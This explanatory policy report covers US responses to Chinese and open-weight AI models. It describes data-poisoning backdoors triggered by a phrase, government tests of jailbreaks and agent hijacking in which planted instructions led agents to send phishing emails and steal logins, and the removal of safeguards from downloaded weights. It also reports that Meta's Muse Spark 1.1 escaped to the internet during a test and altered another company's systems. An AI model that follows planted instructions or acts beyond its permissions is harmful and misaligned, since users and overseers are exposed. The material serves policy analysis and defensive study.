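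| Weak safeguards | Depends on the model and any filters DeepSeek adds | Depends on the model and any filters the host adds | Depends on the model; the user can remove its safeguards |

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, in a model that otherwise behaves normally. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much tampered training text it takes to plant one.

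They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was tiny:

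250 documents × 1,680 tokens each = 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of 260 billion

These results suggest that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

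Fedasiuk cites this study in arguing that Chinese models could carry backdoors. But the finding matters most for attacks by outsiders, who can only add a few pages to someone else's training data. A developer that wants to corrupt its own model can use as many poisoned documents as it likes. The study is therefore about as worrying for American developers as for Chinese ones, since both train on text from the public web.

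The experiments by Souly and colleagues were also far from a working attack. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and in one experiment more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Making a model produce gibberish is also much simpler than making it quietly add a security hole to a bank's software.

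The way users reach a Chinese model affects how someone could exploit a backdoor in it. On its own servers, DeepSeek can change the answers directly, even for a single customer, so it doesn't need a backdoor. When the model runs on an American host or a private machine, an attacker has to get the backdoor's trigger into the model's input, perhaps by hiding it in a web page that the model will read.

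An American host may leave much of the testing to its customers. Nvidia, which offers Kimi K3 in its online catalogue, lists the model's training data as undisclosed and advises developers that testing is essential before deployment.

### What the government's tests measured

The best-known evidence on weak safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

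CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The attacker could be anyone, so moving DeepSeek to an American host would not protect the start-up unless the host added its own defences.

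DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's API, so the slant appears to be in the weights. The results therefore apply to downloaded models and to hosts that add no protection, but they do not show how well DeepSeek's own app blocks dangerous requests.

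A newer Chinese model did much better on several of these tests, so a 2025 figure for one DeepSeek model is a poor guide to Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted attacks designed specifically for it better than other open-weight models did, though less well than closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose, and it was more willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions.

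Some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests also comes from comparing a self-hosted system with hosted ones, rather than nationality. CAISI left the American developers' filters on, because the public can use those models only with the filters. It added none to GLM-5.2, because someone who downloads the model would start without them. This setup fairly reflects what a criminal can get, but CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's API or an outside host might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

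The American and British testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, ran only a selection of cyber tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of the model's hosting setup. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, and the institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

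All these tests may underestimate what a determined user can do with downloaded weights. CAISI tried to defeat the safeguards only through prompts, not by removing them from the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. NIST has identified that model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

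CAISI's other work on Chinese models helps explain their popularity more than their dangers. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models but cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of these four evaluations reported a deliberate backdoor, but none describes a test for one.

### Blocking apps, devices and contracts

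Governments first restricted DeepSeek's own service. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. These measures dealt directly with the danger to personal data, but they did not cover the published weights, so an Italian company could still run DeepSeek on its own servers.

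American states began by restricting their own devices, with Virginia, Texas and New York all banning DeepSeek from them. In Congress, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would extend this ban to federal employees' government devices, and the No Adversarial AI Act would extend restrictions on Chinese AI to all the work of federal agencies. Both were still bills when Fedasiuk described them in April 2026.

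A device ban can in principle cover all three routes, but only on machines the government owns, and only if its wording covers the model as well as the app. A state employee whose laptop has neither the app nor the model could still use a contractor's website that runs on DeepSeek's weights. A ban on an agency's use of the model could apply to that website if the contractor disclosed which model it used.

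The Pentagon has barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts since 30 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied having military ties. The ban can stop the Pentagon from buying Alibaba's cloud services, but downloading Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, requires no contract with the company.

### Restrictions considered after Kimi K3

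Kimi K3 performed almost as well as American models and cost much less, which revived interest in restrictions that the Trump administration had considered in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four:

- Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.
- The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories.
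- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain powers, apparently the same authority as the car rule.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four.

The hosting order could have increased the risk to data. It would have raised costs for American hosts without affecting DeepSeek's API, so the Ohio start-up might have switched from a server in Virginia to one in China. A public warning could have influenced companies however they accessed the models, but it would not have been binding.

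An Entity List designation might also do less than its supporters hope. A source told Axios that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off American access unless companies obtained a licence. However, the House Homeland Security Committee says Z.ai is already listed under its former name, Zhipu, and CAISI could still download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face in 2026. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they receive from it. A listing could still deter cautious firms or prevent a host from giving the developer technical help.

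The decision also depends on diplomacy. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarised in Creative Collaboration's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

After Kimi K3, Uren thought in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list. American officials had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied, according to Just Security. That complaint would apply wherever the model was hosted, even if it ran offline in the United States. A ban meant to punish copying would therefore differ considerably from one meant to protect data.

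*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirmed that no listing over the alleged copying had followed by mid-October. The administration's framework for testing powerful models explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and three other companies of extracting knowledge from American models, but it did not restrict anyone's use of those companies' models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

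In early December 2026 the United States still had no general ban on Chinese models, so private companies could use all three routes. In November the two House committees had called for better tracking of the models in use and for an American alternative. They compared the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove and replace. A model would be harder to remove in one respect, because a company can download, modify and rename it, then build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

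### Fedasiuk's plan

Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, opposes an outright ban and recommends different measures depending on how users reach a model. For services that send data abroad, the Federal Trade Commission would require AI providers to disclose where they process and store data and who can access it. The Commerce Department would prohibit federal contractors and anyone handling sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, countries the US designates as adversaries. That prohibition would cover DeepSeek's API and any app that forwards requests to it without telling users.

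Fedasiuk proposes extending the authority behind the car rule to American hosts. Commerce would require any model that a US cloud company distributes to reach minimum scores on standard safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks. Many Chinese models would fail these tests. Fedasiuk accepts that criminals could download those models elsewhere, but argues that American companies should not help distribute them, just as Google should not host a hacking tool merely because it is available on the dark web.

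For downloads, sites such as Hugging Face would have to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. Fedasiuk also wants Congress to start working out who should be liable when a poisoned model causes harm, and suggests that NIST could certify weights the way independent laboratories certify electrical goods.

The car rule relies on Commerce's power over foreign adversaries' technology. Commerce could use that power to set a cloud threshold for DeepSeek, but probably not for an equally unsafe American model, so a threshold for "any model" would need another law.

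Commerce would also have to decide whether to test the weights alone or the whole hosted service. Testing the service makes more sense, because a host could then pass by adding good filters, and its customers would get the filters too. The choice of tests also matters, because GLM-5.2 could do well on a test of openly malicious requests and still help build exploits.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) proposes a milder version, in which the Commerce Department would set best practices for security testing by cloud companies that deploy and monitor models from untrusted developers. These would be easier to introduce than a legal threshold and could cover hijacking as well as harmful answers. But a host under pressure to cut costs could ignore them unless customers or contracts required compliance.

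Remler also wants Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. The assessments took about three weeks for GLM-5.2 and seven days for Kimi K3. Speed matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Mirrors, derivatives and enforcement

Fedasiuk provides much of the case against a ban, noting that dozens of mirrors (sites that hold duplicate copies) offer the weights of DeepSeek and Qwen, and that intermediaries can disguise requests to a Chinese API. Uko (2026) likewise reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce.

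Part of this objection is too strong. A mirror helps a programmer with a powerful computer, but a bank with auditors is unlikely to risk a penalty by using one. The largest models also need servers, and the companies that rent them out are easy to find. A ban would probably remove Chinese models from most large companies while leaving them available to hobbyists and criminals. It would reduce dependence on China somewhat but do very little about misuse, because a rule against downloading a model would hardly deter someone willing to break into banks. In the South Korean bank breaches of September and October 2026, the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

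Derivative models are a harder problem. Developers with no connection to the Chinese state have fine-tuned thousands of models from Chinese weights, and a broad ban could cover them all. The car rule is an unhelpful precedent because a single Chinese component can make an entire self-driving program count as Chinese. Under the same test, a medical model that an American hospital adapted from Qwen would be illegal, even if it ran offline and had passed every safety check. But if Commerce exempted derivatives, a company could evade the ban by making a trivial change to DeepSeek's weights and renaming the result.

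Fedasiuk admits that the narrower proposals have weaknesses too. Many customers would ignore a label about where their data goes if the service was cheap. Strict rules for American hosts and download sites could also push developers towards foreign ones with no checks, including hosts in China. A cloud threshold would also have to either cover or exclude customers who rent an empty server from Amazon and install DeepSeek on it. If the threshold covers only models that Amazon offers, customers can quickly avoid it this way. If it covers rented servers as well, Amazon would have to inspect what its customers run, including those who rent servers to keep their data private.

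## The dispute over published weights in the United States

Fedasiuk's plan would bar American cloud providers from offering a Chinese model until it had passed safety tests. The US government already has a voluntary scheme for testing American models before release. According to people who heard officials explain the scheme in August 2026, it exempts models whose weights the developer plans to publish, even though published weights cannot be withdrawn. The exemption is defensible while American open-weight models trail Chinese ones that anyone can already download, but it would be hard to defend if an American developer took the lead.

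### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary testing framework. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

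A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners, which would presumably use the early access to repair their own software. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. It doesn't mention whether a model's weights are open or closed.

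That distinction was part of the framework that officials presented to companies on 4 August. The most precise account is in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), where several people briefed on the meetings said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported the same day that open models from US companies such as Nvidia were exempt. Axios describes the exclusion as covering all open models, but whether it includes foreign ones hardly matters because the scheme is voluntary. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

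During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part. They asked companies for versions as close as possible to the final product, which makes sense because later training and filters can change how a model behaves.

The people briefed said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Ramkumar's sources expected the scheme to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might fall outside it. The benchmark in the order measures only cyber capabilities, so it might miss a model that was unusually good at helping people make pathogens.

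### How voluntary is it?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI delayed the broad launch until the administration gave its approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing a review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards.

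The threat behind the scheme works best against hosted models. If Nvidia published a dangerous model without a review, a letter like the one to Anthropic would not stop the downloaded copies from running, so only a review before publication can change what people receive. According to the August accounts, however, the framework exempts from review the developers that officials can't pressure after release.

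### What has happened to the exemption

The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies at the August meeting that they might add open-weight models later. Nine days after the meeting, PYMNTS (2026), citing WIRED, reported in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

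Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the framework is still secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) says they include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown.

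Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, since a developer could use a published benchmark to make a model look weaker than it is, but could hardly misuse a description of each party's duties and deadlines.

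The secrecy would be a particular problem if the framework now covers open models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. They might have to follow rules that their bigger competitors have seen but they have not. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the process.

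Officials have also tried to limit what the public learns from tests. In June they told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Gizmodo. The pause had either ended or allowed exceptions by July, when CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### The companies' letter

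The exemption followed a public campaign. The launch of Kimi K3 had revived talk of a ban on Chinese models. Eight days later, on 24 July, a large group of companies including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon issued an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

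The signatories first argue that open-weight models improve access and competition. A start-up or university can build on one without paying to train its own, and can save the most expensive models for the few tasks that need them. Because anyone can run the weights, suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications have to compete for customers too. Users also gain control, since they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and change providers without losing what they have built.

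The signatories also argue that open weights can improve safety. If most of the economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may be unable to see when one goes wrong. Many people can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories argue that defenders need comparable models to find vulnerabilities and practise their response.

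The arguments about control and resilience are the most convincing, because they follow from having a copy of the weights. A company that ran its own model in June 2026 did not lose it when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because most Linux users have every reason to install a patch that fixes a flaw, but criminals would 

want to refuse corrected weights.

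The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it argues that the government should not prohibit open weights. It says very little about testing a model first and publishing it if the results are acceptable. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but the harm from published weights may first become clear when it is too late to withdraw them.

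Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Fireworks and Together charge for hosting them. Anthropic, the most prominent company that refused to sign, sells access to closed models. White House adviser David Sacks and others accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business.

Some opponents of open weights make an economic argument. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced ones. A company may hesitate to spend billions on training if a rival will soon give away a model nearly as good. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes Ball's claim. It also points out that the government's complaints about Chinese laboratories concerned fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, not the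 publication of weights.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points on access, competition and customer control.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger exists whether or not that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He therefore proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against companies that train models on the outputs of American ones at industrial scale.

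His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may well increase these risks, because developers can't easily apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a release. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

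Amodei also rejects the assumption that wide access favours defenders. In cybersecurity, a defender with a good model can find and fix security flaws before an attacker uses them. In biology, someone might make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The letter's argument about defence mostly concerns software, so it does not address the biological risk.

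The two sides are closer than the public quarrel suggested. Neither wants a ban, and the letter praises rigorous evaluation. They disagree about whether a capable open-weight model should have to pass a test before anyone can download it. Amodei's plan has a large gap, which he acknowledges. It works only if the tests are global, so China would have to agree to them. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

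### Marginal risk

A test is useful only if officials know what result should stop a release. One answer is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

If criminals would cause $100 million of damage a year with existing tools and $104 million with a new model, the model's marginal risk is $4 million a year. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to measure marginal risk, in which researchers compare open models with tools that people already had, such as search engines, and take existing defences into account. Much of the earlier research on misuse had not done so.

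Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not whether its answer was correct or would help a novice more than a library could.

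The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* applies similar reasoning to hacking. Within weeks of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had obtained comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. The institute concludes that restricting one model does not stop a capability from spreading. The evidence is relevant but limited, because the firms were experts searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws. A criminal with less skill and no such hint might still gain a lot from the stronger model.

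In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the president on open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

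In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report. Open-weight models can now do things that were speculative in 2024. In October, for example, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, whereas Meta's Llama family led in 2024, so American restrictions would now affect less of what people can download. The government collects some of the evidence NTIA wanted, but it has classified its main benchmark.

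Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers release many models in succession. If ten releases each increase the damage by 4%, the total rises by about 48%, because 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48. Each increase looks minor because the baseline already includes the earlier releases. A regulator would need to compare new models with a fixed reference point as well as with the latest rival.

An open-weight model may be no better at hacking than Fable 5, but Fable's filters block much of that work and Anthropic can ban people who attempt it. The more relevant baseline for criminal use is therefore usually the best model a would-be criminal can already download.

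### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Open-weight developers could defend publishing their models much more easily if other people couldn't remove the safeguards. Ordinary safety training can usually be undone, because it teaches a model to refuse questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether.

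Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried the first approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. While training their model, they repeatedly simulated someone fine-tuning it for harmful use and adjusted the weights to resist this. They reported that the protection held through hundreds of steps of further training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the test could make the safeguards fail. The strength of a durability claim therefore depends on the range of attacks tested.

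Removing dangerous material before training has produced better results. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which text related to biological threats had been filtered out. The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered ones on tests of the dangerous topics but did as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

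Even after filtering, the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general science it had learned. Filtering will probably help much more with biology than with hacking. A developer can leave out specialised virology and still have a good assistant, but the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

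A related approach trains the dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model, which the developer can then delete. Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using small models and ordinary biology from Wikipedia in place of dangerous knowledge. Relearning the material took seven times as many steps after deletion as after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. In his post, Amodei describes more recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods work on large models, a developer could offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers and publish a version without the dangerous part.

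These experiments also help answer a common objection to testing open-weight models, that criminals will not use the version that was tested. Testers can meet this objection by modifying the model as a criminal would before they test it. MacCarthy replies instead that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. That reply is weak, because a host can watch for both and close the accounts involved.

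Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish. The company was judging its own product, but a government laboratory could run the same kind of test.

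### Exempting the models nobody can recall

The argument for testing open-weight models first is mostly that the public stays exposed to their dangers for longer. Suppose a developer learns 30 days after release that its model gives real help with a serious kind of attack. If the model is hosted, the developer blocks the requests the next day, and the public is exposed for 31 days. If the weights are published and people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the exposure lasts 730 days, about 24 times as long. A test that finds the problem before release therefore prevents far more harm when the weights are published. These figures are illustrative, and defenders may shorten the period of danger by repairing the software under attack. Comparable fixes take much longer in biology, where Amodei expects the worst problems.

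MacCarthy has a good example of the odd results an exemption can produce. In August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had reached the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's mistake and had altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It is hard to see why the decision to publish should spare the newer model a review. (If Ramkumar's sources are right, Meta might not have had to submit the older one either.)

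The best defence of the exemption is that American open-weight models currently add little to the danger. The leading one, Amazon's Ergo, trails the best closed models by almost three months more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro does. By the time an American company publishes a model with a given capability, officials should normally have seen that capability in a closed model months earlier, and criminals can often get it from a Chinese model. Reviewing Ergo would delay a legitimate American product by up to a month without restricting access to Kimi.

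That delay could also harm security. Companies that want to run their own model will use a Chinese one if no American model is good enough. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption may reflect a wish for more American open models. The R Street Institute adds that China appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. If China imposes them, companies that depend on those models would need an American replacement. A secret review with no clear standard could discourage smaller developers from providing one, and a mandatory review would also raise free-speech objections.

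This defence depends on the current ranking of models, which a single release could change. It is also weaker for specialised models, because a model that trails the leaders on general tests might still be the best available at designing proteins or finding flaws in industrial equipment. Officials might not have seen that ability in any closed model, and there would be no equivalent Chinese model already available to make the release redundant.

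The change reported in August would add open models once they reach frontier-level capabilities. That would solve part of the problem, depending on what officials mean by "frontier". If they mean the best closed models, an open-weight model three months behind would escape review even if it were the best hacking tool anyone could download. It would be better to compare open-weight models with other downloadable models. Ergo could then go ahead without a review unless it stood out in a dangerous speciality. An American model that overtook Kimi would need a review, and would be tested with its safeguards removed. A fixed limit on the most dangerous capabilities would still be necessary, because otherwise a series of small advances could pass one at a time.

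Enforcement would be easier for American models than for Chinese ones, because the developer is within reach of US officials and no copies of the weights are online before publication. But it would require the authority to block publication. Under a voluntary framework, a company whose model fails evaluation can still publish it, and officials could then punish the company but not retrieve the weights.

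## Export controls on model weights and on rented chips

Export law lets the US government require a licence before anyone sends a product abroad, a power that its voluntary testing framework lacks. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created such a requirement for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but never enforced it. Commerce deleted the requirement in November 2026, in the same document that restricted how Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries. Chips are a more practical target than weights, because a large data centre is hard to hide and a file of weights is easy to copy. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models, but it does very little to prevent misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

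### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins and so knows early whether the finished model will need a licence.

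The control depended on where the weights went. An American company with a model above the threshold could answer requests from Brazil on servers in Virginia without a licence, because the weights stayed in the United States. It would have needed a licence to install the same weights in a Brazilian company's data centre, but not to publish them for everyone.

BIS exempted published weights mainly because the best open-weight models were then less capable than the best closed ones, and because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a licence can't protect capabilities that anyone can download. The first reason has since weakened. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed one, and it was Chinese, so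 an American licence would not have stopped its publication.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule's effects. But BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce's regulations therefore still contained an unenforced licence requirement for weights when it wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. That requirement would have been little help, because it covered the weights file, which Anthropic was not sending to customers.

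### Publishing as a way out of export law

The exemption for open weights followed a much older principle that US export regulations generally do not apply to "published" technology or software, meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Books, open conferences and public websites all count. An engineer who emails a controlled design to a colleague in Shanghai may need a licence, but anyone can send that colleague a journal article containing the same design. The exclusion lets scientists publish without asking permission, and officials do not have to try to control information that foreign governments can get from public sources.

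Under the 2025 rule, a company would have broken the law by sending closed weights to one laboratory in Shanghai without a licence, but not by publishing them for anyone to download, including that laboratory. Exempting publication makes some sense for a scientific discovery, because everyone benefits and no rival gains an exclusive advantage, but it makes much less sense for a model that can help people attack hospitals.

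The exclusion also helps Chinese models to spread. If a Chinese company's weights are stored on an American server, they leave the United States whenever someone abroad downloads them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese legal scholars who conclude that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as publishing them under American law, and who expect the models to circulate worldwide in a way US regulators will find hard to block. Some newer licences, however, make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. A government lawyer could argue that a model under such a licence is not fully published, although a limit on how people use a file is not obviously a limit on passing it on.

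BIS can narrow the exclusion, and has done so before. Computer files that enable a machine to make gun parts can remain controlled even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for certain weights, but a ban on foreign downloads would be difficult to apply to a public website. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The second objection is more damaging, because even a control that kept an American model from criminals abroad, at least until someone leaked it, would not restrict domestic users.

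### Whether weights are speech

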